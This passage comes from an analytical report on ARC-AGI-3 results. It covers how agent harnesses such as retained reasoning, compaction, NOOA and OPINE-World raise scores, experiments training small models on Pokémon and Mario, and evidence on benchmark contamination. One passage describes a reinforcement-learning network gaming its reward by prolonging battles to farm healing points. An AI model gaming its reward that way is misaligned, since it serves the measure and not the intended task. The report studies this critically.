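Retained reasoning fixes the first problem. With it, OpenAI saw GPT-5.6 Sol think less before each action and stick to its strategies better. Compaction addresses the second, because the summary can keep a rule the model discovered on level 1 after the frames are gone. Compaction also keeps the context window emptier, and OpenAI says a fuller window slightly impairs performance.

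This doesn't necessarily contradict *DeLoop*, which found that summaries made a small model repeat itself more. *DeLoop* compared summaries with a full history, while OpenAI compared them with a history whose beginning was missing. OpenAI also trains its models to work with both settings. GPT-5.6 Sol may have been unusually bad at leaving itself notes because its usual settings make them unnecessary.

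OpenAI had an interest in the result, and it tested only one model, on public games. It didn't publish a score for either setting alone, and it switched to a newer version of its API at the same time. Its explanation is convincing mainly because ARC Prize later found a similar effect with Astra on private games.

The 38.3% also led to a misleading comparison. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared it with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5's score comes from the semi-private games, so the two numbers don't show which model was better.

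### Astra at six levels of effort

ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort in both harnesses. The cost of each run is in brackets.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 points |
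| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 points |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 points |

At maximum effort, Astra fell 37.3 points short of a perfect score in the Standard harness, and switching to the Provider Adapter recovered 35.9 of those points. Astra could evidently work out nearly all these games, and it lost most of its points in the Standard harness because it failed to carry forward the information it needed.

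In the Standard harness, more thinking helped a great deal between low and maximum effort. This makes sense if Astra had to reconstruct its understanding on every turn, since longer thinking would let it reconstruct more. In the Provider Adapter, the six scores vary by only 3.2 points, and a single game is worth 1.8 points. With one run per condition, their order means very little. The scores are also too close to the ceiling to show whether more reasoning would help in harder games.

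People still cared which of the six scores they quoted. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's draft announcement gave 98.6%, which matches the run at maximum effort, and the published version gave 99.99%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, call it "benchmaxxing" when a company reruns a test under different conditions until the number improves. Here, choosing the best effort level raised the score by about one point, while choosing the harness raised it by at least 36.

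The oddest result is that Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with low effort in the Standard harness. The gap of nearly 18 points is probably too large to be luck. With private reasoning switched off, the model may do its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, it would think briefly in private and then lose the result. Comparing the length of Astra's visible replies at the two settings would test this.

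The Next Web also points out that Astra without reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points. Astra can still reason in its visible text when effort is set to none, so this result doesn't show that it can win these games without reasoning. If "none" switches private reasoning off, there is no private reasoning to retain, so compaction or some other difference in how the adapter handles the history must explain most of the 61.5-point gain at that setting. ARC Prize didn't test the adapter's features separately.

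The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every effort level. In the 167 cases where both harnesses solved a game at the same effort level, it used 49% fewer tokens in total and ran about 3.66 times faster. If ARC Prize ran all 80 public and semi-private games at all six effort levels, those cases are only about a third of the 480 possible, and presumably the easier ones.

The model still matters. Astra scored 62.7% without retained reasoning, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with it. The two scores come from different sets of games, but retained reasoning clearly didn't bring GPT-5.6 Sol up to Astra's level.

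### Writing the game's rules as a program

Other harnesses go further and have the model write a program that imitates the game. Furgale, Klingler and colleagues (2026), in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents*, describe NOOA, a general framework in which a model acts by writing and running Python code. For ARC-AGI-3 they added a 50-line set of instructions, which they call a skill. It tells the model to write two functions:

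$$z = \text{encode}(\text{frame}), \qquad \hat{z}' = \text{predict}(z, a)$$

The first function reduces the 4,096 cells to the few facts *z* that matter in the game. The second predicts what those facts will be after an action *a*. The model then takes the action, encodes the new frame and compares the result with the prediction. If the two differ, the model's understanding of the rules is wrong and it repairs the program. Once the predictions are reliable, the model can use the program to search for a winning sequence of actions before playing it.

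*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes, for example, the game ft09, in which clicking an answer square moves it to the next colour in a fixed order, and neighbouring goal squares show which colour it should have. The facts are a list of the squares' colours, and the prediction is that a click will advance one of them. In later levels, a click may also change nearby squares. The first such click contradicts the prediction, which immediately shows that the model needs another rule.

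Writing a program also suits the scoring, because RHAE doesn't count tool calls or reasoning steps as actions. A model with a correct program can try thousands of move sequences in it without taking any actions in the game. But the model has to understand the game first, because searching a wrong program is useless.

Furgale and colleagues ran NOOA on the 25 public games with a two-hour limit. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 scored 50.2%. In the official harness, GPT-5.5 had scored only 0.43% on the semi-private games. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score was 13.3%, and Furgale and colleagues call the 6.4-fold difference a harness effect, but they warn that the comparison is only indicative because the budgets differed.

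Two other runs help explain the gain. With GPT-5.5, replacing the program-writing skill with one that simply had the model work from hypotheses lowered the score from 50.2% to 41.7%. Keeping the program-writing skill but replacing NOOA's memory system with plain text files lowered it to 38.4%. That memory system lets the model save, search and correct its own notes, and automatically brings up related ones. So most of GPT-5.5's score came from what the runs with either skill had in common, including the ability to run code and keep notes, and not from the instruction to write a model of the game.

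Those differences could partly be luck, since there was only one run per condition. But NOOA also replaced a much more elaborate system called DreamTeam, most of which turned out to be unnecessary. DreamTeam had six specialised agents, 1,821 lines of instructions for their roles and a 4,690-line engine for checking predictions.

### Choosing what to test next

A program can only contain rules that the model has discovered, so a model that never touches a certain button will never predict what it does. *OPINE-World* tries to prevent this by keeping a tally of what each action does to each type of object in each situation. From the tally it estimates the probability of each effect *e*, and then how uncertain the outcome is:

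$$q(e) = \frac{1 + C(e)}{m + n}, \qquad \eta = \frac{-\sum_e q(e)\log q(e)}{\log m}$$

Here *C*(*e*) is how often the effect has occurred, *n* is the number of trials and *m* is the number of possible effects. Suppose clicking on a door can open it or do nothing. Before any trial, the uncertainty η is 1. If the door opens five times out of five, η falls to about 0.59. If it opens three times and does nothing twice, η is about 0.99. In a game without randomness, a mixed record means the model is overlooking a condition, such as the colour of the character. The harness uses the tally to direct the model towards poorly tested actions and missing conditions.

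Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78.4% and finished 20 of the 25 public games with this guidance, compared with 58.2% and 12 games without it. In two games, g50t and dc22, the unguided version kept repeating similar sequences of actions and left other interactions untested. Making it explore at random didn't solve the problem and often interfered with its plans.

The 20-point difference is much more informative than the paper's headline claim that the harness raised Opus 4.8 from 1.5% to 78.4%, because it comes from the same model playing the same games with most of the harness unchanged. The headline claim compares ARC Prize's official score on the semi-private games with a score on the public ones.

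Courtis and colleagues also list other systems' public scores, leaving out systems that used much stronger models. DreamTeam scored 38.1%, *Continual Harness* 20.5%, and OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent harness, only 5.2%. A harness with tools was therefore far from enough for models of that generation to score well.

It may be sufficient for newer ones. NVIDIA developed another agent system, AVO, to speed up the small programs that run on graphics chips. It has a persistent memory and a supervisor that steps in when the main agent stops making progress. On ARC-AGI-3, NVIDIA gave it text grids and did not specifically instruct it to write a model of each game. With Claude Opus 5, AVO completed all 183 public levels in 6,624 actions. Strands Agents, which also makes a general-purpose agent kit, claims a score of 99.95% with the same model.

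| Harness | Model | Score on the public games | Levels completed (of 183) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.3% | |
| NOOA, writing a program | GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.1% | 170 |
| NOOA, writing a program | GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 118 |
| NOOA, working from hypotheses | GPT-5.5 | 41.7% | |
| NOOA, program but no memory system | GPT-5.5 | 38.4% | |
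| OPINE-World | Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.4% | 160 |
| OPINE-World without guided exploration | Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.2% | 126 |
| AVO | Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 183 |

Switching from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol in the NOOA harness added 35 points, while changing the harness around GPT-5.6 Sol added 72. The size of each gain depends on which models and harnesses are compared, so these numbers don't measure the relative importance of model and harness in general. If the comparison had started from Astra in the Provider Adapter, no harness could have added more than a point or two.

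### Why scores on the public games count for less

A harness builder can watch the harness fail on a public game, change it and try again. Even if the code contains no knowledge of a particular game, the builder ends up keeping the ideas that work on those 25 games. Newer models may also have trained on the games or on discussions of them. People also tend to publish their best system, so outsiders see fewer of the low scores.

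The researchers took precautions against simpler forms of cheating. Furgale and colleagues blocked internet access, hid the names of the games and checked the logs for leaks. Courtis and colleagues blocked the model's access to the network and the games' source code. These measures stop a model from looking up an answer during play, but they can't remove knowledge the builder or the model already had.

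This is less of a problem for comparisons within one paper. Any prior knowledge Opus 4.8 had of a public game would be available both with and without OPINE-World's guided exploration, so it can't easily explain the 20-point gap. The builder could still have tuned the full version more carefully than the reduced one.

The semi-private games would be a better test. ARC Prize's policy allows it to check selected open-source submissions on them, with a maximum cost of $10,000. At NOOA's reported cost of less than $20 per game, all 55 games would cost at most about $1,100. One encouraging sign from private games is that The Duck, which ARC Prize compares to the Duke harness, won the first round on Kaggle. But beating other small entries doesn't show that a stronger model would still score around 85% on private games.

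### Four kinds of help

These harnesses provide help of very different kinds, and many of them combine several.

| Kind of help | Examples | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Retained reasoning, compaction, note files | Discover the rules and decide on every move |
| Computation | A Python session, search through a program | Work out what to calculate and write the code |
| General strategy | Advice to predict and check, guided exploration, a supervisor | Find the rules of the particular game |
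| Knowledge of the benchmark | Tricks for this style of puzzle, recorded human moves | Sometimes very little |

Memory is the harness feature that is most reasonable to count as part of the model. GPT-5.6 Sol produced all of its retained reasoning itself, and giving that reasoning back adds no information about the game. Human testers also remembered their thoughts from one move to the next. Compaction is a little different because the company designs the summarising method, but it too can only preserve what the model has already found out.

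Computation is harder to classify. If a model writes a correct simulator for a game that nobody has explained to it, the understanding is the model's, but the speed and accuracy of the search come from the computer. Scores achieved with code are therefore unsuitable for claims that models beat people at learning games, but they are quite relevant to jobs, where an AI agent will usually have a computer.

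A general strategy comes from a person, at least at first. Advice to test predictions also applies to debugging software and running experiments, so it is not specific to ARC-AGI-3. But a model that needs this advice has shown only that it can follow a scientific method, not that it would have chosen one. Stronger models seem to need less of this advice. Astra wrote its own planners and a program to check its predictions when ARC Prize gave it a place to run code.

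OPINE-World's guidance is partly general strategy and partly knowledge of the benchmark. Keeping track of untried actions is useful almost anywhere, but treating every mixed result as a sign of a missing rule works only if the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, as it does in ARC-AGI-3. Courtis and colleagues acknowledge that the method would need significant changes to work in environments that involve chance.

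A harness can include knowledge of the benchmark without including a list of solutions, and that knowledge clearly isn't the model's own ability to learn. AVO came from another field, but NVIDIA borrowed parts of its game interface from VISTA, a harness made for ARC-AGI-3. The 100% score still has some value, but the borrowing weakens NVIDIA's argument that the result shows a general agent transferring to a new domain.

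### The dispute over the official harness

OpenAI defends its settings by arguing that retained reasoning and compaction are standard in ChatGPT and Codex, so a test without them measures a product that hardly anyone uses. It also says that at least once before, it had traced a surprisingly low score to a generic harness that dropped the model's reasoning.

ARC Prize initially replied that a standard setup without provider-specific settings made comparisons fair. But the same setup can affect different companies' models differently. According to The Decoder, part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had used an older interface for OpenAI's models that lacked features Claude's interface had. If so, the official test may have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage.

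François Chollet then ruled out harnesses built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He allowed general-purpose settings if nobody had developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and every customer could use them. He acknowledged that this creates "a potential parity issue" between companies, but considered it acceptable if they clearly report the settings and the cost.

This rule allows retained reasoning and compaction. NOOA is general enough by itself, but its 50-line skill for ARC-AGI-3 isn't. The rule depends on why someone made the help and who can use it, and much less on what the help does, so a general code tool could pass even though the human testers had none. ARC Prize handles such tools separately by leaving them off by default.

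ARC Prize now reports scores from both harnesses, using the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions and the Provider Adapter to show how well each model does with its provider's own memory features. The Next Web objects that the 99.9% score belongs to an assembled system, while the product on sale is a model. But it notes that the adapter uses documented features that any developer can call, so customers can buy those too.

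The Provider Adapter score seems more relevant for judging whether a model could handle an unfamiliar job, because an employer has no reason to switch off the model's memory. The Standard score still helps show how well a model chooses what to record, which matters in any project too long for its context window. However, ranking companies by Provider Adapter scores compares their memory systems as well as their models.

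Chollet's condition that the settings were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 is also difficult to check. ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that the adapter preserves, and a company can change how its compaction works without renaming the feature. Outsiders can confirm that a setting is available to every customer, but they mostly have to trust the company about what it was designed to do.

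## What happens when models are trained on games

Comparing harnesses shows how much the surrounding software adds to a finished model, but not which part of its training made it good at games. To find that out, researchers have to change the training and keep the test fixed. Several groups have done this with small models, training them on games and then testing them on the same game, other games, or problems unrelated to games.

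### A small network learns Pokémon Red

Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025), in *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network with about 2 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on this game alone. The network was not trained on walkthroughs or any other text. At each step it received the last three screenshots, small and in grey, along with a map of the places it had visited, its Pokémon's health and levels, and a list of completed events. A training run used 32 copies of the game and took about 36 hours.

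The goal was to get through Cerulean City, about 20% of the way into the game. The researchers skipped the errand with Oak's parcel because it involves walking back and forth. They also gave the network Squirtle, a starting Pokémon that does well against the first gym leader.

The reward had four parts. Each event, such as beating an important trainer, earned 2 points. Each newly visited tile earned 0.005, so one event was worth 400 tiles. Healing earned points in proportion to the health restored. The last part depended on *L*, the combined level of the player's Pokémon:

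$$R_{\text{level}} = 0.5 \times \min\left(L,\ 22 + \frac{L - 22}{4}\right)$$

Each level up to a total of 22 earned half a point, and each level beyond that earned an eighth of a point. The researchers chose 22 because it is a reasonable total for facing the second gym leader, and they wanted to discourage endless training after that.

They then changed parts of this setup. The table gives the share of games in which the network reached each goal, at the best point in training.

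| Setup | Beat first gym leader | Reached Cerulean City | Beat second gym leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward, Squirtle | 99% | 85% | 27% |
| No level reward | 95% | 79% | 31% |
| No healing reward | 99% | 91% | 7% |
| No exploration reward | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ten times the exploration reward | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Full reward, Bulbasaur | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| No healing reward, Bulbasaur | 97% | 26% | 0% |

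Without the exploration reward, the network hardly left its starting point. With ten times the reward, it explored constantly and avoided battles because they used up steps. With Bulbasaur, the network failed because it learned to prolong battles with the bats in Mt. Moon almost indefinitely. The bats drain health, and Bulbasaur has a move that drains it back, so the network earned points each time Bulbasaur recovered. Bulbasaur healed about 399 times per game, compared with 13 for Squirtle.

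The training method also made the network give little weight to distant rewards. When it could choose its first Pokémon, it consistently took Charmander, a poor choice against the first gym leader, because Charmander was one step closer than Squirtle. Each step of delay reduced the value of a reward by 0.3%. The gym leader was more than 3,000 steps away, so a reward there counted for only about 0.01% of its full value. A language model that has read about the game can make this choice correctly without playing.

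No version reached the third gym, which is behind a tree. To remove the tree, the player has to find the item that teaches Cut, teach the move to a suitable Pokémon and use it from a menu. Nothing earlier in the game requires any of these steps, and Pleines and colleagues concluded that the network would need another reward to learn them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet won that gym's badge at about the same time, apparently without practice, though its training data included text about the game.

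### How much the reward gives away

*Beating Pokemon Red with RL and <10M Parameters* (March 2025) announced that a network had finished the whole game. The network had about 5 million parameters and, according to the project's page *RL Algorithm and Policy*, could remember at most about the last 1,000 steps. One commenter objected that the reward seemed to "smuggle in" outside knowledge for critical parts such as Team Rocket and the Safari Zone. That is a fair objection to calling the result discovery. The network still had to learn which buttons to press, but the reward marked which events mattered, and working that out is much of what a new player has to do.

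*PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) shows how much design can go into just a game's opening minutes. Its network earns points for new tiles, new maps and reaching tall grass, and loses points for pressing the same button repeatedly or returning to the same spot. The researchers also removed the Start and Select buttons and split the opening into three lessons. The share of attempts with heavy looping fell from 41.2% to 4.7%, though the penalties targeted the same behaviour that the researchers counted as looping. After 500,000 steps, the network still won only about half its battles against the rival.

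A language model can supply some of this knowledge instead. Heatz, the team that won the PokéAgent speedrun, had a language model divide the route into subgoals and write a script for each. Karten and colleagues report that the team then trained a network to imitate the scripts and improved it with reinforcement learning. The runner-up used reinforcement learning with rewards tied to milestones, but no such scripts, and took nearly twice as long. The two systems probably differed in other ways too, so the scripts may not explain the whole gap.

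In the competition's battling track, the organisers' networks learned from more than 4 million records of human play and 18 million records of battles between programs. Teams that built on these networks took 13 of the 16 places in the final tournaments.

### A vision model learns Super Mario Land

After Claude Fable 5 finished FireRed, Karten (2026) pointed out that his group had already trained a small open model, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, to play from images alone. *Odysseus* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), which has Karten among its 13 authors, probably describes the same work. But the game in that paper is Super Mario Land, in which the player mostly runs right and jumps, so playing it is a much narrower achievement than finishing a Pokémon game.

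On each turn the model sees the current frame and a prompt explaining the buttons and the goal. It describes the scene, reasons about it and names up to two buttons. The reward is how far Mario has moved to the right, which takes far less knowledge of the game than the Pokémon rewards. But before training the model with this reward, the researchers trained it on about 5,000 frames from two walkthrough videos, each paired with a description, reasoning and a move written by OpenAI's o3.

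A level can take over 100 turns, which makes it hard to work out which moves were good. If Mario clears four gaps and falls into the fifth, a single score for the whole attempt treats all five jumps alike. Shi and colleagues therefore trained a small second network to predict how much further Mario would get from each frame. They judged each move by the difference between what happened and the prediction:

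$$A_t = \sum_{i \ge t} \gamma^{\,i-t} r_i - V(o_t)$$

The sum measures progress after turn *t*, giving less weight to later progress, and *V* is the prediction from the frame. A positive result means the move turned out better than expected, and training makes such moves more likely. The researchers ignored moves with negative results because these made training unstable. On a difficult stretch of the first level, methods without the second network improved little or not at all.

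The full training used five levels and about 195,000 attempts. The table shows the average distance travelled on those levels.

| Model | Average distance |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 310 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 348 |
| GLM-4.6V, the best of the large models tested | 513 |
| Qwen3-VL before training | 270 |
| After training on o3's answers only | 262 |
| After reinforcement learning only | 1,355 |
| After both | 1,512 |
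| Maximum possible | 2,316 |

Most of the improvement clearly came from reinforcement learning. If the model had mainly needed to learn the game's format, training on o3's answers should have helped, because they used the same format. This control is only partial, because that training was very brief and may hardly have changed the model. The trained model's lead over GPT-5.4 doesn't show that it is a better player in general, because it had practised these levels and GPT-5.4 presumably hadn't.

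Shi and colleagues intended o3's answers to improve the model's vision and knowledge of the game, and reinforcement learning to improve its choice of moves. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) supports this division. It reached the conclusion in its title by using both kinds of training on a 3-billion-parameter vision model, with games such as FrozenLake, where the player must cross a slippery grid without falling into holes. In Super Mario Land, however, reinforcement learning alone increased the distance travelled fivefold, so either the model already saw well enough to get much further, or this training improved its vision too.

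### From one game to another

*G1* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on each game separately. A model trained this way has to be tested on a different game before its score can show whether its skills transfer. Bredis, Dereka and colleagues complained in *Enhancing Vision-Language Model Training with Reinforcement Learning in Synthetic Worlds* (2025) that earlier work had seldom tested whether skills carry over beyond the simulator where a model learned them.

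Shi and colleagues did test this, at several distances from the training.

| Test | Improvement over the original model |
|---|---|
| The five training levels, from the start | 459% |
| The same levels, from 50 positions chosen by the researchers | 32.2% |
| Five other levels, from 50 chosen positions | 41.5% |
| Super Mario Bros., all 32 levels, from the start | 23.1% |

The model improved in every test, but by far the most where it had practised. When both tests began from chosen positions, the model gained at least as much on the other levels as on the training levels, so it probably learned something general about playing Mario as well as the details of particular levels. Starting from those positions may also have left less room for improvement than starting at the beginning of a level, so part of the drop from 459% may come from the test itself.

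Some of the walkthrough frames came from the other five levels, so those levels weren't entirely new. This probably didn't matter much, since training on o3's answers alone gave no improvement on the five training levels.

Super Mario Bros. has different levels and graphics, but the player still runs right and jumps over things. A model that learned only to jump more often might get further in both games without understanding either any better. Testing a script that runs right and jumps at random would show how much of the 23.1% requires more than that. A puzzle game or a role-playing game would be a much harder test of transfer.

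Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) covers a wider range of games. The company trained Gemini Flash-Lite, one of its smaller models, on three research environments and seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky and Valheim. Most of the game data was recorded human play. The model takes the screen and an instruction as input and outputs keyboard and mouse commands. Google DeepMind mixed in non-game training data so that the model wouldn't lose its other abilities.

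Google DeepMind kept some games out of SIMA 2's training. One was ASKA, a Viking survival game that first became available in June 2024, so Gemini was unlikely to have read much about it. Minecraft was also held out, but Gemini must have read a great deal about it. Google DeepMind reports robust generalisation to unseen environments. But ASKA involves gathering materials, crafting and building, as several of the training games do, and one of those, Valheim, is also a Viking survival game. SIMA 2 also receives instructions on what to do, whereas an ARC-AGI-3 player has to discover the goal.

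Comparing SIMA 2 with its predecessor can't isolate the effect of game training, because SIMA 2 also added Gemini at its core. The better comparison is with the same Gemini model before game training. Even then, the model without game training might do badly just because it hasn't learned the command format or how far to move the mouse. Learning these things would help in any game with a keyboard and mouse, without making the model better at understanding new rules.

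SIMA 2 can also keep learning in a new game without recordings of human play. One Gemini model proposes tasks, SIMA 2 attempts them, and another Gemini model scores the attempts. Once SIMA 2 has practised in a game, its score in that game no longer measures transfer from other games.

ByteDance's *Game-TARS* (2025) used far more training data, over 500 billion tokens. It reports nearly human-level generalisation in web games the model had not seen, twice the previous best success rate in Minecraft, and better results than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in shooting games. Only the web-game result is clearly about transfer. The training data also included records of AI agents doing other tasks and general data combining text and images. To show that the games were responsible for the results, one would have to train the same model with the game data replaced by an equal amount of other data.

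### From games to other kinds of reasoning

Some researchers make the bolder claim that playing games can improve a model's general reasoning. *SPIRAL* (2025) argues this for zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The model plays against itself, so its opponent improves along with it, and a trick that beat an earlier version may stop working.

*Play to Generalize* (2025) uses two games with different purposes. In Snake, two models each steer a snake on a 10-by-10 board, and a snake that hits a wall, itself or the other snake loses. The designers expected this competition to encourage reasoning. In Rotation, the model sees a pair of images and must work out the angle of rotation between them, using another pair whose angle it knows. Rotation already resembles an exercise from a spatial reasoning test, so it would be less surprising if practising it helped with geometry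 than if practising Snake did.

A higher maths test score after game training could have causes other than the games themselves. Reinforcement learning may teach a model to reason for longer, finish its answer or put the answer where the marking program checks. A good control would give an identical model the same amount of training on something else, reward it for well-formed answers, and limit both models to the same length of reasoning. If the game-trained model still did better, its advantage would probably come from the games.

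*Odysseus* provides a useful comparison, because Shi and colleagues also gave their models tests unrelated to Mario.

| Training | MMMU (university subjects) | MathVision (mathematics with images) | RealWorldQA (photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.00 | 54.64 | 71.11 |
| o3's answers only | 70.44 | 55.00 | 71.37 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 70.22 | 54.44 | 70.72 |
| Both | 70.77 | 53.52 | 71.11 |

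Tens of millions of turns of play didn't noticeably improve the model's other abilities. Shi and colleagues present these scores as good news because the training didn't damage those abilities either. Most of the largest gain, 1.77 points on MMMU, appeared after the model had trained on o3's answers but before it had played any games.

The games differ too much from those in *SPIRAL* and *Play to Generalize* for this result to count as a failed replication of either. Super Mario Land mainly rewards timing, while a two-player game can require thinking several moves ahead about what an opponent will do. Qwen3-VL had also already been trained to follow instructions, so it had less to gain from practice in answering properly than a model with less of that training. Still, the result is a good reason to doubt that practice at just any game improves reasoning.

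### From code and mathematics to games

Companies train frontier models heavily on code and mathematics, and increasingly on using computers. For these models, the more important question is the reverse one, whether that training alone could make them good at unfamiliar games. None of the experiments above tests this, since they all train on games.

Some indirect evidence suggests that it could. On a difficult stretch of Super Mario Land, a network trained from scratch needed about twice as many samples as Qwen3-VL to play equally well, even with its choices reduced from 22 button combinations to eight sensible ones. Something from Qwen3-VL's earlier training must have helped it learn the game. This may have been general knowledge about images and actions, or what the model had read about Mario, whose name was in the prompt. Qwen3-VL played badly before practice, so its advantage was in how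 quickly it learned.

The reasoning models' lead in the games that o1 invented also suggests that reasoning training transfers to games, but those models differed from the others in other ways too.

Karten and colleagues compared models' scores in Pokémon battles with their scores on ordinary tests, including coding and mathematics, and found some evidence against a simple link between the two. Two underlying factors explain more than 90% of the variation in ordinary test scores, but only 27% of the variation in battle scores. However, the comparison is small and is between different models, so it can't show how more training on code would affect any one model.

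The kind of training probably matters. *SIMA 2* argues that language and vision models are poor at acting in virtual worlds because nobody has trained them to act or to understand what their actions cause. That argument is reasonable for models trained only on text and images. It applies less to a coding agent that runs a program, reads the error and tries again, and hardly at all to a model that learns to use a computer by clicking and looking at the next screenshot. A model with that practice has already learned something about testing an idea and changing its plan, which is most of what ARC-AGI-3 requires.

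A direct experiment would train three copies of one open model for the same length of time, one on code and mathematics, one on computer use, and one on unrelated tasks. None of the training data would include games. All three copies would then play newly generated games in the same harness, with the same limit on reasoning. If the copies trained on code or computer use clearly beat the third, it would show that a model can become good at unfamiliar games without training on games.

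## Whether developers trained for these tests

Experiments on small models can show what training on games does, but outsiders can't rerun the training of a frontier model. They have to rely on what the companies disclose and on signs of such training in the models' behaviour. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do not seem to have said publicly whether the models that scored above 90% on ARC-AGI-3 were trained on similar games.

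### What the companies have said

The clearest denial concerns Pokémon. David Hershey said Anthropic had not trained on the game, but he was speaking only of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which never finished it. Anthropic doesn't appear to have said the same about Opus 4.7 or Fable 5, which did finish Pokémon games. Anthropic had some reason not to train on the game, at least at first. The Information describes Hershey's project as a way of tracking Claude's development, and training on the game would have spoiled it for that purpose. One viewer of the stream argued that if Anthropic had wanted to train for Pokémon, it would have done so well before Opus 4.7.

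Anthropic has been more specific about the older ARC tests. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the report released with the model), Anthropic said it had trained the model on the public ARC-AGI-1 data but denied "any training specifically for ARC-AGI-2". In the card's changelog, it later corrected its description of the data to a reshuffled split of both the public training and test sets, and added that it had not trained on the semi-private set.

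The word "specifically" matters because ARC-AGI-2 took its public training tasks from ARC-AGI-1, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). Training a model on the first test's public data therefore also prepares it for the second. This is not improper, since ARC Prize publishes those tasks for training, but it means that ARC-AGI-2 was not entirely new to Opus 4.5.

OpenAI changed two harness settings for the test that produced the 99.9% score. In its best-known assurance, a footnote in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI states that these changes "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3". This assurance does not cover what the model trained on.

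European law also requires OpenAI to describe its training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) doesn't mention games, but it does disclose that OpenAI used synthetic data for "targeted training objectives", including tasks and formats for which little specialised data exists. Puzzle games resembling ARC-AGI-3 would fit that description, but so would many other kinds of task.

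According to the summary, OpenAI crawled the web until about May 2026 and collected some other data as late as August 6. The public ARC-AGI-3 games came out in March, so Astra's training data may well include material about them. OpenAI also trains on some conversations from ChatGPT and Codex, depending on users' privacy settings. Anyone who used Codex to work on the public games could therefore have added to the training data without OpenAI intending it.

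Google openly trains some systems on games, including SIMA 2, which is built on Gemini. In *From Atari to EVE Online*, Moufarek and Bolton (2026) describe a "growing portfolio of games for AI research" and a new partnership with the studio behind EVE Online, a space game with thousands of players. They want to use the game to study memory, continual learning and planning over weeks or months. But they don't say whether data from any of these games is used to train the general Gemini models that ARC Prize tests.

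### Buying places to practise

Companies pay for simulated environments where models can practise. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people about this market. An environment might be a copy of a spreadsheet program, and it usually comes with tasks and an automatic grader. They cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year. Coding and mathematics came first, and office work is now growing quickly. Barber and Denain don't name video games among the main areas.

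Developers commonly buy copies of websites. SemiAnalysis puts the price at about $20,000 per site and reports that OpenAI bought hundreds to train and develop ChatGPT Agent.

The evidence that companies want game data is weaker. According to a summary of Heath in *AI Labs Compete for Video Game Data to Train World Models*, major AI labs offered to buy Medal, a site where players share clips, for its data. These clips would be most useful for models that simulate or move around in realistic worlds, so the labs may not have wanted them for language models. In an essay in Every, Good Start Labs argues for training AI on games, but the company has an interest in the idea.

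Labs may have trained on puzzle games even though there are no reports of them buying any. Barber and Denain found that labs were building more environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities confidential. A puzzle game is also much easier to make in-house than a convincing copy of Slack.

### The colour code

A model's output sometimes shows what it was trained on. The best example is from ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which use static puzzles instead of games. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after some change, and the player must work out the change and apply it to a new grid. People see coloured squares, while models receive the colours as numbers from 0 to 9.

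ARC Prize's prompt for Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Google's model that reasons at length, did not mention ARC-AGI or its colours. The model still wrote in its reasoning, "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC uses those colours for 3 and 6. A model that knew ARC's ten colours but assigned them to numbers at random would have a 1 in 90 chance of getting both right. The usual colour numbers of a computer terminal can't explain the match either, because they use yellow for 3 and cyan for 6.

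Chollet and colleagues take this as strong evidence that ARC data was well represented in the model's training, and that seems right. They believe that developers' models have overfitted to both tests, "accidentally or intentionally", but they can't tell whether it was deliberate or how much it raised the scores.

The colour code doesn't help a model solve a puzzle, since the numbers work just as well, so it matters only as evidence of what Gemini was trained on. Gemini could have learned the code from an ordinary web crawl, because people have been publishing ARC puzzles, programs and discussions since 2019. The code therefore shows that Gemini's training data included ARC material, but not that Google trained the model on millions of puzzles.

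Replays of ARC-AGI-3 can reveal similar traces. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists the games those models mistook the test for. Besides Tetris and Pong, the list includes MiniGrid and CoinRun, which researchers use to train and test game-playing programs. The models may only have read about these. Still, a model that had practised on thousands of ARC-style games would presumably have recognised that style before guessing Breakout, so the list is decent evidence that neither model had much such practice in the spring. ARC Prize published highlights from Astra's replays but didn't discuss whether they contained signs of training for the test.

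### How millions of puzzles could replace reasoning

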